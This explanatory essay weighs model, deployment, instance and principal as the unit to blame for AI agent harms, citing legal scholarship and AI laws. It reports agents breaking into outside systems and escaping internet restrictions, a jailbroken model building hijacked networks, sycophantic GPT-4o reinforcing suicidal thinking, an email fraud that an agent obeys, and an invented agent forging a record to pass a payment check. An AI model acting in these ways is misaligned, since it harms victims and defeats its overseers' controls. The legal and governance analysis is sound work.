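# Model, deployment, instance or principal: choosing the unit of attribution for AI harms

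## The four units and what an attribution is for

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, running code or paying bills without a person approving each step. When an agent does harm, a court, a bank, a regulator or the firm that runs the agent must decide what did it. The unit of attribution is the thing they say committed the harmful act and then target with a freeze, a ban or a claim for damages. The main candidates are the trained model, the deployment that a firm builds on it, the single running instance, and the principal, which is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Some legal scholars add the group of AIs that pursue a common goal.

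The unit of attribution is rarely in question for human wrongdoers, because a person has one body. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that fingerprints, passports and employment records all presuppose a living body that stays the same through sleep, conversation and changes of role. An AI agent has no such body. Its weights can run in many places at once, under different instructions and for different owners, and an operator can duplicate a running copy mid-task.

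### From one set of weights to many actors

"Model" means the trained weights, wherever they are running. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns the text it receives into text or commands. A developer trains a model once, and training fixes these numbers. The weights are a file, so two machines that hold the same file run the same model.

A deployer then puts the model to use by writing standing instructions, connecting tools such as email or a payment system, setting up a memory store, and supplying credentials. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on an account. The model together with all of this is a deployment. The developer and deployer may be the same firm. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the deployment level, since an attacker can insert false instructions or steal a key without changing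 the weights.

An instance is one running copy of a deployment, with its own context (the text the model is currently working from) and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a user and a history of interaction, so two people's chat sessions are separate instances. A single deployment can run as thousands of instances at once.

A single instance can run across several machines, so it can't be identified with any one of them. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic served its Claude models to millions of users through three channels and on three kinds of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while a single chip works on many conversations in parallel. An investigator who seized one server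 would therefore find parts of many agents on it, and perhaps no complete agent.

An invented example shows all four units together. Calder Tours, a travel company, licenses a model and configures it to book hotel rooms, pay the hotels and answer travellers' questions. The company connects the model to its email and payment account, and gives it a shared file of hotel details. On a Monday morning, forty copies are running, one for each tour group.

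- The model is the set of weights, which a hospital and a games studio also use for their own work.
- The deployment is Calder's booking agent: the weights plus Calder's instructions, tools, hotel file and payment key.
- The instance that looks after the Lisbon tour has read the Lisbon emails and knows nothing of the emails about Vienna, unless someone has put them in the shared file.
- The principal is Calder Tours.

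If Calder had bought the booking agent ready-made from a software company, that company would be the deployer and Calder would still be the principal.

The units do not nest neatly. One deployment can draw on several models, as Chan and colleagues note of ChatGPT. A deployment can also continue after its model is replaced. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and its memory, identity file and task records carried over. They claim only mechanical continuity, not that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

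### Terms that do not match

Writers use "agent", "instance" and "workload" for different things, so a reader can easily mistake a claim about one unit for a claim about another. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an isolated running context with its own model session, credentials and memory, which is an instance in the sense given above. Otsuka and colleagues use "agent" to mean a deployment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that, in practice, an agent's identity is often just a client ID, the name under which a piece of software registers with a service.

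| Source | Its word | What the word picks out | Word used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuka and colleagues | agent | a model configured with instructions and tools | deployment |
| Otsuka and colleagues | workload | one running process or container | the process that runs an instance |
| *Towards an Agent Operating System* | agent | one running context with session, credentials and memory | instance |
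| Chan and colleagues | instance | a user and a history of interaction | instance |
| Beckmann and Butlin | virtual instance | a model as it takes part in one conversation | instance |
| Beckmann and Butlin | physical instance | the hardware running a model for a time | hardware |
| Zhao and Zhao | agent | lasting identity, memory and code, whatever model runs them | closest to deployment |

"Agent" on its own remains the loose word, for use where the choice of unit is still open.

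Some services switch a conversation from one model to another partway through, for instance from a standard model to a slower one that reasons at length. This raises the question of whether to count one instance or two. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, so the same interlocutor continues after the switch. Beckmann and Butlin count one virtual instance per model, and so two. They are concerned with where a mind might be, while an investigator needs to know which record to follow. Since the same record continues after the switch, it is simpler to treat the conversation as one instance.

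### Forking, sharing memory, passing on credentials

Forking an instance creates a second instance that starts from the first one's state and then runs separately. Suppose the Lisbon instance has spent the morning negotiating with a hotel, and the software copies that history into a new session. One session continues to negotiate the room rate, while the other is instructed to try a rival hotel. The two sessions now receive different messages, and neither receives information about the other unless something connects them. Both still use the same weights, which the fork does not copy. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a fork as starting with a copy of the original's history and leaving the original unchanged. Agent Client Protocol's *Session Fork* (2025), a proposal for a common technical standard, gives the fork its own session identifier and does not require it to keep the old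 identifiers of individual messages. The same morning's work can therefore appear in two records under different identifiers.

Forking is also ordinary. A user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a branch, and Chan and colleagues recommend treating each branch as a separate instance. They would still let a branch's identifier include information about its ancestor, since a malfunction before the split may affect either branch afterward. Software can also merge the inputs of two instances into a third while the first two continue to run.

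"Fork" has other meanings in the literature. Zhao and Zhao reserve the word for a new agent that has its own identity and private memory and is under separate control. They call running one saved state concurrently "replication". Other engineers compare creating any sub-agent to a fork. In the narrower sense used here, a sub-agent that starts with a fresh task and none of its creator's history is a new instance but not a fork.

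Instances share memory when they read from and write to the same store. The Lisbon instance notes in the hotel file that a certain hotel wants payment in advance. The next day, an instance handling another tour starts with an empty conversation, loads the file, and pays in advance without having contacted the hotel. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which tests how well agents retain an installed identity, isolates this effect. For each combination of profile and model, it opened 32 fresh conversations that shared one stored state. Updates to that state carried over from one conversation to the next, but the dialogue did not.

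A human wrongdoer cannot split in two or give an accomplice his memories. If an embezzler could split halfway through a fraud, both resulting people would remember planning it and could then act in different cities. An embezzler can tell an accomplice what he remembers or leave her a note, but she can check his account against her own past. An AI instance, however, keeps nothing between sessions by default, so the shared store may be the only past it has.

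Passing on a credential is more familiar, since people lend bank cards and tell each other passwords. An instance does it by including a key in its instructions to a sub-agent, or by saving the key in shared memory. The bank's computer accepts the key from the recipient because the key is valid. A credential can also spread without anyone handing it over, which is new. If an operator copies an agent's files to a second server and the files include a working key, both copies can spend. Zhao and Zhao observe that both also carry the same identifier, and concede that their own safeguards cannot restrain a detached copy with usable credentials; someone has to revoke the key or have the account provider refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that the agent itself cannot transfer. Many organisations do not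 work this way. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared keys.

An instance's lineage includes the instance itself, its copies, the agents it created, the agents that share its memory, and the agents it passed credentials to.

### How many actors?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder's Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult an analysis service built on GPT-7, and a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's automation, coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection can improve by 60 per cent. The householder declines to look at the technical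 details.

Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. One or more AIs had found weak security settings and entered default passwords, which is a felony under American computer-crime law. The householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service with its own AIs, and that an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent. The Qwens shut down months ago, and MeshBoost maintains that its AIs only relay what users supply.

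The number of AI actors in the story depends on the unit. Counting by model gives at least three: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, plus whatever is behind MeshBoost. Counting by deployment gives five: the householder's Claude app, Alexa, the analysis service, the Qwen cluster and MeshBoost. There is a sixth if the unclaimed build belonged to someone else. Counting by instance gives eighteen Claudes, plus the GPTs and Qwens. Counting by principal gives one householder and an unknown number of others, because the unclaimed Claude may have been working for MeshBoost, or may have existed only for the length of the intrusion.

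Even the seventeen copies are ambiguous, because the story leaves open what was copied. Arbel and colleagues note that copying an agent may mean copying the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. In the terms above, copying the weights alone yields the same model and perhaps nothing else in common, adding the standing instructions yields another instance of the same deployment, and copying the whole conversation yields a fork. Their answer is to distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's act to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another by their goals.

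### Stopping, compensating, holding responsible

A count is only useful for some purpose, and there are at least three: stopping the harm, compensating the victims and holding someone responsible. Three sources give overlapping lists of these purposes. Chan and colleagues want identifiers so that people know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system, whom to investigate, and how to pursue redress. Arbel and colleagues discuss responsibility, deterrence and restitution. The *Singapore Consensus* lists intervention separately from attribution after the fact.

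Stopping the harm means reaching everything that could continue it, including copies and anything else that holds the same key, and doing so quickly, often before anyone knows who was at fault. Compensation requires somebody with money. AI systems currently have no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a claimant could collect nothing from an instance, even if it were still running. Responsibility depends on whose decision or failure to take precautions led to the harm, and on who would act differently next time if sanctioned.

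In an invented example that again uses Calder Tours, a fraudster emails the Lisbon instance, posing as a hotel chain that has changed its bank account. The instance saves the new account number in the shared hotel file and pays £9,000 into the account. Within the hour, five other instances that have not seen the email read the file and pay the same account for their own groups. Travellers arrive at hotels that have not been paid.

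Shutting down the Lisbon instance would achieve little, because the false number is still in the file and thirty-nine other instances can read it. Shutting down the model everywhere would stop the payments but also cut off the hospital and the games studio. The deployment is the unit that fits, so Calder suspends its booking agent, revokes the payment key and corrects the file. But the deployment has no money, so the travellers seek compensation from the principal, Calder, which they paid and which has a bank balance and perhaps insurance.

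Responsibility depends on facts that neither of those steps required. Suppose the developer had learned two months earlier that the model obeys payment instructions in incoming mail under every configuration tested, and had told no one. Then much of the blame belongs with the model and its developer. If instead the developer had published a warning, and Calder had removed the rule that an employee must phone a hotel before changing its account number, the fault lies in the deployment and with Calder, which configured it. To find out which of these happened, an investigator would start with the history of the Lisbon instance, the one unit that none of the three remedies targets.

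## The case for the principal

The simplest way to settle which agent caused a harm is to ask whose agent it was. On this view, only persons can answer for harm, including companies and other bodies that courts treat as persons. Calder Tours answers for what went wrong whether it ran one copy of its booking agent or forty, though the number of copies may help explain the failure.

### Duties among human beings

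Two American law professors developed the argument in an exchange about robots. Calo (2015) warned that "much is arguably lost" by pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, agreed that society was a long way from treating robots and AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities. He concluded that the key question for law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when these machines create benefits or cause injuries. Balkin limited the claim with the words "at least at this early point in history", which Arbel and colleagues leave out when they quote him. He based his conclusion on the machines of 2015 and left open whether later ones could be held responsible.

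In *Responsible AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) apply the argument to software that books trips and runs sales. They point out that lawyers and computer scientists use the word "agent" for different things. A legal agent is a person who acts with the principal's consent and under the principal's control, and who can bind the principal, for example by signing a contract. A software agent is a tool that extends what its user can do. If courts treated the tool as a person, people could use powerful software while escaping responsibility for it.

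Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

The principal can be held responsible even if the law of agency does not apply to software. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, and uses agency doctrine only as an analytical framework. A court could still find Calder liable for carelessness or for breach of its contract with the travellers.

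The same argument appeared in 2026 as an objection to calling AI agents "rogue". Agents under test had broken into the systems of outside companies, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and many of the firms responsible used the word to describe their models. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of Tenable objects that such an agent almost always does what its developers optimised it to do, by a shortcut they failed to anticipate. Calling it "rogue" makes a software failure sound like a rebellion and lets the vendor blame the agent. Tenable is a security vendor, and the remedies Montel favours are security controls, but his point about blame doesn't depend on them, since the firms chose to run the tests.

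The State of California has taken the same approach in court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are allegations, but they concern decisions that people at a company made, and a court could rule on them without establishing which agent broke in.

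Some supporters go further and claim that machines cannot be responsible because they lack consciousness, free will or real intentions. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that positive law is a social construct, so lawmakers can attach responsibility to whatever they choose. Holding a machine responsible need not let people escape responsibility, because the law could hold both the machine and its operator responsible. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes an intermediate position, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties without being legal persons. The case for the principal is therefore stronger as a practical argument than as a claim about the nature of responsibility.

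### What a principal has that an agent lacks

Principals have assets, usually have an address, and can take precautions. Calder's travellers would claim against Calder because it has assets. They can serve papers at its office, whereas the Lisbon instance may have ended before anyone noticed the missing money. If Calder expects to pay for the next fraud, it has a reason to bring back the telephone check, cap the agent's daily spending, or buy a better agent.

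The principal is also a convenient unit because it stays the same however many times its agent is copied. If forty instances work for Calder, there is still only one defendant. Under company law, as Arbel and colleagues point out, a corporation can be responsible for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee did it. By the same reasoning, travellers who could show that some instance of Calder's agent had paid the fraudster would not have to show which one.

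### Thin identity and the bank's customer

They would still have to connect the payment to Calder, and thin identity is meant to let them do that. Arbel and colleagues compare it to know-your-customer rules, which require a bank to establish who a customer is before opening an account. An investigator who traces stolen money to that account then finds a name attached to it. Thin identity would likewise let an investigator trace an AI agent's payment, message or login to a person. It would also make licensing possible. A patient could check that the company behind a medical agent had a licence, and a regulator could find the company behind an unlicensed agent.

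Prosecutors also need this connection. US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Blycha and colleagues observe that such a case depends on establishing who deployed the agent, what authority it had, and where its authorised access ended. They say existing technical protocols for agents record none of these.

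Even under thin identity, an investigator has to tell one principal's agents from another's. In a variation on their home-network story, Arbel and colleagues describe a user who tricks a single instance of GPT-7 into ignoring its restrictions and has it build a network of hijacked machines. GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwen instances, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. An investigator who stopped at the Claude would arrest the wrong person. The investigator does not have to tell the fifteen Qwens apart, since the same user is behind all of them.

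Many principals will also prefer to stay hidden. Criminals have an obvious motive, but Arbel and colleagues note that even careful users risk liability just by running an agent, which gives them some reason to make its acts hard to trace. Hiding is also easy, since starting another instance takes almost no effort, while a bank customer who wants anonymity has to steal an identity or set up a shell company.

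### Principals out of reach

Knowing who the principal is has limited use if that person is bankrupt, dead or in a country whose courts will not help. Arbel and colleagues raise all of these difficulties, and also the case of a principal nobody can locate, but they regard them as practical obstacles and think the deeper problem lies elsewhere.

Supporters of the principal can reply that most agents need other people's cooperation. An agent that books hotels needs hotels and a payment company to deal with it, and they can refuse an agent that has no identified person behind it. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations admit only registered agents. Insurers could also apply pressure. Montel expects developers to build in firm limits if insurers refuse to cover companies whose agents lack them. A legislature could go further and require insurance before an agent handles money, as many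 countries do for cars, so that victims could recover from an insurer if the principal couldn't pay.

The reply works for commercial transactions but not for break-ins. Someone who downloads an open model, runs it on a private machine and breaks into a hospital's network needs no permission from the hospital, so there is no equivalent of the bank that checked the customer's passport.

Even so, a victim who cannot find or collect from the principal gains nothing by suing the instance, which has no money. Some losses will therefore go unpaid, but that is no reason to prefer another unit for compensation. The objection is stronger when the aim is to stop the harm, because a hosting company can shut down an instance without knowing who rented it, while freezing all of a principal's accounts requires identifying the principal first.

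### The careful principal

Arbel and colleagues give more weight to cases where the principal did nothing wrong. They imagine a legal system in which only Wal-Mart can be liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should sometimes be liable, because a manager may have ordered the killing, company policy may have encouraged it, or better screening or supervision might easily have prevented it. Usually, though, a murderous employee is pursuing private aims that the company cannot know, and no employer can watch every employee all the time. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it, so the law needs a way to act on the employee directly.

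They argue that AI agents present the same problem. The people who train, configure and instruct an agent may all take due care and still be unable to predict its decisions. Checking every decision would use up the savings that made the agent worth having.

Suppose Calder had kept its telephone rule, which lets the agent pay a new account number only if the hotel file shows that an employee has called the hotel. One evening, an instance that is about to lose a block of rooms writes a false record of a call and sends the money to a fraudster. Calder had tested the agent for dishonesty and found none.

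A supporter of the principal would first question whether Calder was really so careful, since the agent could write to the record that was supposed to restrain it and Calder could have prevented that. Montel would hold a business liable for damage that follows from giving an agent full write access to a production database. Blycha and colleagues add that in negligence law, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the precise way it came about. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible things, so a firm that deploys one can no longer claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

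The employer comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Calder can decide which files its agent is able to change, while Wal-Mart cannot decide which objects an employee is able to pick up. Desai and Riedl think the way programs connect to one another may restrain software agents better than rules restrain human agents.

These replies leave fewer principals blameless, but some remain. In those cases, a court or legislature could impose strict liability, which would make the principal pay even without fault. Balkin calls this a traditional solution, but warns that it may stifle innovation in a developing field and may not suit criminal law. Blycha and colleagues think it would discourage people from using agents unless they could manage and insure the risk.

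If the principal is not liable, the victim may bear the loss. Waltermann describes this position in German contract law, where a software agent has no legal capacity to act. If the operator can show that it broke no contractual duty of its own, the other party bears the loss. It is less troubling when an employer escapes liability for a human employee, because the employee remains answerable. Arbel and colleagues cite a California decision that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a sexual assault by an employee, because the assault fell outside the scope of his employment. That employee could still be sued and prosecuted, but if Calder escapes liability for its agent, no one else is answerable.

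If only persons can answer for harm, then they must therefore sometimes be liable without fault, or some innocent victims will receive nothing. Liability without fault would compensate victims but do less to prevent harm, because a principal who has already taken every worthwhile precaution can only pay or use agents less. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must also give the AI itself a reason to behave. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, argues that the tools that discipline human agents cannot do this, because AI agents have no reputation to protect and do not feel deterrence.

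### Several principals

Cheong and co-authors raise the separate difficulty that an AI agent may answer to several parties at once. An estate agent takes instructions from a client and owes that client loyalty, whereas an AI agent follows rules from at least four sources. The trainer produces the weights, the host sets standing instructions, a developer adds further prompts and tools, and the user gives it a task. When these conflict, developers' instructions override the user's for safety and security. The user may have the least control over the agent even when it is supposed to serve them.

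Two examples show how the legal roles vary. In the first, a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline, even though the agent seems to work for the traveller. In the second, a fictional literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author is a principal, and the author's legal agent is LitAI, the company.

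*Agents Aren't Agents* rules out treating the AI as a subagent working under LitAI, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's. The AI has nothing to pay with and cannot be relied on to follow the author over LitAI. The paper concludes that the provider should be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. In practice, providers' terms of service often weaken that responsibility by capping damages or sending disputes to private arbitration.

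The objection shows that the reasons for choosing the principal can apply to different people. The author benefits from the pitches, LitAI configures the agent, and a developer elsewhere may be the only one who can correct a fault in the model. Balkin had already listed an owner, an operator, a retailer, a hardware designer, an operating-system designer and programmers as possible defendants for a single robot. Each might foresee that some injury would eventually happen without foreseeing the particular injury that occurred.

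A defender can reply that courts often deal with several defendants. Montel makes the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the deploying business responsible for the permissions and access it grants. How to divide the damages between them is a separate question, but having several responsible firms is no reason to blame the software. "Whose agent was it?" may therefore have more than one answer. The claim that the answer must be a person or a firm still stands, but an investigator has to examine the model and the deployment to find out which.

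### One responsible person for a collection

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture meant to fix the answer in advance. A register links every AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal instruments state what the agent may do, and software checks each governed act against them before the act takes effect. When several firms are involved, the instruments also record how the firms have agreed to divide responsibility, so that insurers can price the risk. Such an agreement would help Calder and its supplier, but it would not ordinarily bind a traveller who had never signed it.

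The proposal deals with copying by grouping agents into "collections". An agent may create a copy of itself or a sub-agent with a different function, and Blycha and colleagues call either one a replicant. The agent and its replicants form a collection if they all act under authority derived from one responsible legal person.

Before the agent starts work, Calder would decide whether it may replicate, for what purposes, how many times, and on which machines. When the Lisbon instance requests a helper, the software would check the request against that policy. If the request passes, the helper would receive its own entry in the register, under its creator's entry, and a credential that grants no more than the creator's permissions. If the helper later requests human approval of an unusual payment, the request would go to the responsible person at Calder, because an agent may not approve requests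 from replicants it created. Calder could cut off every sub-agent below the orchestrator by revoking the orchestrator's authority.

The design borrows from an old rule of agency law, under which human agents may not delegate their authority without the principal's consent. The rule does not bind software, but Blycha and colleagues think its rationale may apply more strongly to agents that can create other agents faster than anyone could review them. Calder consents when it writes the policy, before any helper exists.

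For registered copies, this largely preserves the case for the principal. Four thousand instances could be traced to Calder as reliably as forty, and Calder could stop them without working out which were forks and which were fresh sub-agents. However, the collection is narrower than a lineage because membership depends on whose authority an agent acts under. An agent from another firm that reads Calder's hotel file shares memory with Calder's agents but is outside their collection. In the home-network story, the householder's Claude and MeshBoost's AIs would belong to different collections even if the intrusion needed both. The register would list both principals, but someone would still have to work out what each side's agents had contributed.

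A copy made outside the register poses a harder problem. Blycha and colleagues say it "stands outside every legal loop". Registered businesses can refuse to deal with it, and Calder can revoke the authority of the agent that created it. The instruments can also make Calder liable for unregistered copies of its agent, which gives Calder a reason to prevent them. But the authors concede that nothing in their design stops someone from copying an open model onto hardware outside the system. If nobody can trace such a copy to Calder, the liability clause does not help the victim.

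Even a fully registered collection can cause more harm than its principal can pay for. Blycha and colleagues rely on layers of safeguards, and multiply the chances that each one misses an unlawful act to get the chance that they all do. If three independent safeguards each miss one unlawful act in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each copy attempts one such act, the expected number that succeed is 0.04 for forty copies and four for four thousand. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures erode the benefit. They therefore spread the safeguards across different models and organisations, and leave measuring how well the design works to future simulations.

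Calder's bank balance does not grow with the number of copies of the agent it runs. The proposal limits the value of what each agent and the whole collection may do, and Calder could set the overall limit at a sum that it or its insurer could cover. This would work for hotel payments, but not for an agent that got into a defence contractor's network, where the damage is unrelated to what the agent was allowed to spend.

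## The case for the model

People who favour the model as the unit start from the possibility that a fault lies in the weights. Every copy has the same weights, so stopping one copy, or one company's copies, leaves the fault in all the others. When Calder suspends its booking agent, for example, the hospital and the games studio go on using the same model. If its weights incline it to obey payment instructions in incoming mail, a fraudster who can no longer target Calder can write to the hospital's accounts department the next day.

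Such a fault is a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Arbel and colleagues give a real example. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, ChatGPT agreed with users so readily that it encouraged their dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thinking. OpenAI traced the behaviour to how it had weighted the rewards in training, including signals from users' feedback, so ending one of those conversations would not have protected the next user.

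### Recalling a product line

A regulator who treats the model as the unit of attribution can act without knowing which instance caused which harm, and without waiting for harm to occur. A car maker that finds a weak brake pipe likewise recalls every car that has one, including the many that have always stopped safely. In the home-network story, the Qwen instances were gone, but their weights presumably still existed, and anyone could run them again.

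In some ways a recall suits models better than cars. Copies of a weights file stay identical, while cars of the same make wear differently. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also withdraw it within minutes, without contacting owners.

The comparison is also weaker because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools, while a bad brake pipe is dangerous whoever drives the car. The hospital's copy may have the same tendency as Calder's but no payment account to use. Before a recall, somebody therefore has to show that the fault lies in the weights, by running the model under different configurations and checking whether the behaviour returns. Each configuration needs more than one run because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

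### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, describes a catastrophe as something a model does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers incidents in which a "frontier model" gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A single incident must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, which is far more than the £9,000 in Calder's case.

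SB 53 uses the model to define incidents, and it places every duty in this part of the statute on the developer. The developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation.

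Arbel and colleagues object that SB 53 does not explain how to attribute an evasion of control to a model that runs as millions of instances, starts sub-agents or shares its weights with other deployments. This matters little for reporting, because the developer must report the incident whichever instance caused it. It would matter more if the state had to choose what to shut down, but SB 53 gives it no power to do so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the law firm ZwillGen lists this among the stricter requirements that SB 53 omits. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

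SB 53 can still stop a model indirectly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements that companies' policies share. A large developer that wrote such a condition into its framework and then ignored it would break the law, but it could rewrite the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Where no such condition applies, a model can keep running after its developer has reported it.

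### Europe's power over the market

The European Union can go further. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out a power to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. In European product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to products customers already have. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that such requests are backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

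The Act's definition of systemic risk explains why it regulates at this level. The definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through all the products that other firms build on a model. European law also provides a remedy one level down, for high-risk AI systems, which are closer to deployments. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, national authorities can recall such a system if its provider fails to correct problems such as a missing registration.

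The European Commission's power over models has applied since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it plans to start with technical dialogues with providers and keep stronger powers, such as recalls, in reserve. A provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models.

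The model stays on sale during a dialogue. Withdrawing it would end its supply in the Union but leave it running elsewhere. For example, a travel company in Dublin would lose its booking agent, but Calder could keep using the same weights if it were based in London.

Market restrictions on a model also do little about an agent that misbehaves before release. A bill in the US House of Representatives would cover that case. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

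### What OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its own models several times without such an order. In September, an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It did not resume training the model involved, and would lift the wider pause only once further safeguards were in place. OpenAI said the pause did not affect its less capable models or use of the most capable ones without tools.

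In September, OpenAI stopped work on a whole class of models after one agent broke out. That would be consistent with a belief that the other models might do the same. But the incident also exposed a hole in the internet restrictions, which any capable model might have found, so OpenAI could have paused work to repair the restrictions without believing that the weights were at fault. The pause shows that a developer can stop its models as a group, but it is weaker evidence that the models were at fault.

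An earlier pause supports the argument better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design new evaluations.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. The August measures, like the September one, first specified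 a group of models and then an activity involving them.

### Naming the model

A recall notice has to name the product. The most exact name for a model is a weight hash, a short code computed from the whole weights file. Identical files give the same code, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. Anyone who holds the file can check the hash, but Calder cannot, because the developer keeps the file and sends back only the model's outputs.

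Calder sees a version name, a label the developer chooses. An agent can give a false name, as the unclaimed Claude in the home-network story may have done. There may also be a model card, which describes the training data, intended uses and test results. SB 53 lets developers satisfy its reporting duty with a model card. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a card is only a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the running model is the one it describes.

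These identifiers work best for a model that nobody has changed. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, produces new weights and a new hash, though the behaviour may hardly differ. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) considers two models that differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning. Whether to recall both depends on when the fault arose. A fault from the original training run may be present in every model derived from it, so the recall should cover them all. If one company's fine-tuning introduced the fault, the recall can be limited to that company's version.

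Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, and the new model may learn the old one's flaws along with its skills. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation, fine-tuning and expanding an existing model among the ways a developer might avoid rules based on the amount of computing used in training. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the computing used in the developer's later fine-tuning along with that of the original training run. It also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year.

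The opposite problem arises when the name stays the same and the weights change. Suppose the developer replaces the model behind Calder's agent on Monday night and keeps the old version name. An investigator who tests "the model" on Tuesday may find nothing wrong, because the weights the agent was using when it paid the fraudster are no longer in service. SB 53 requires a new report only when a modification is substantial, and requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also count a new feature that leaves the weights unchanged as a substantial modification, if the change is significant enough to need a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

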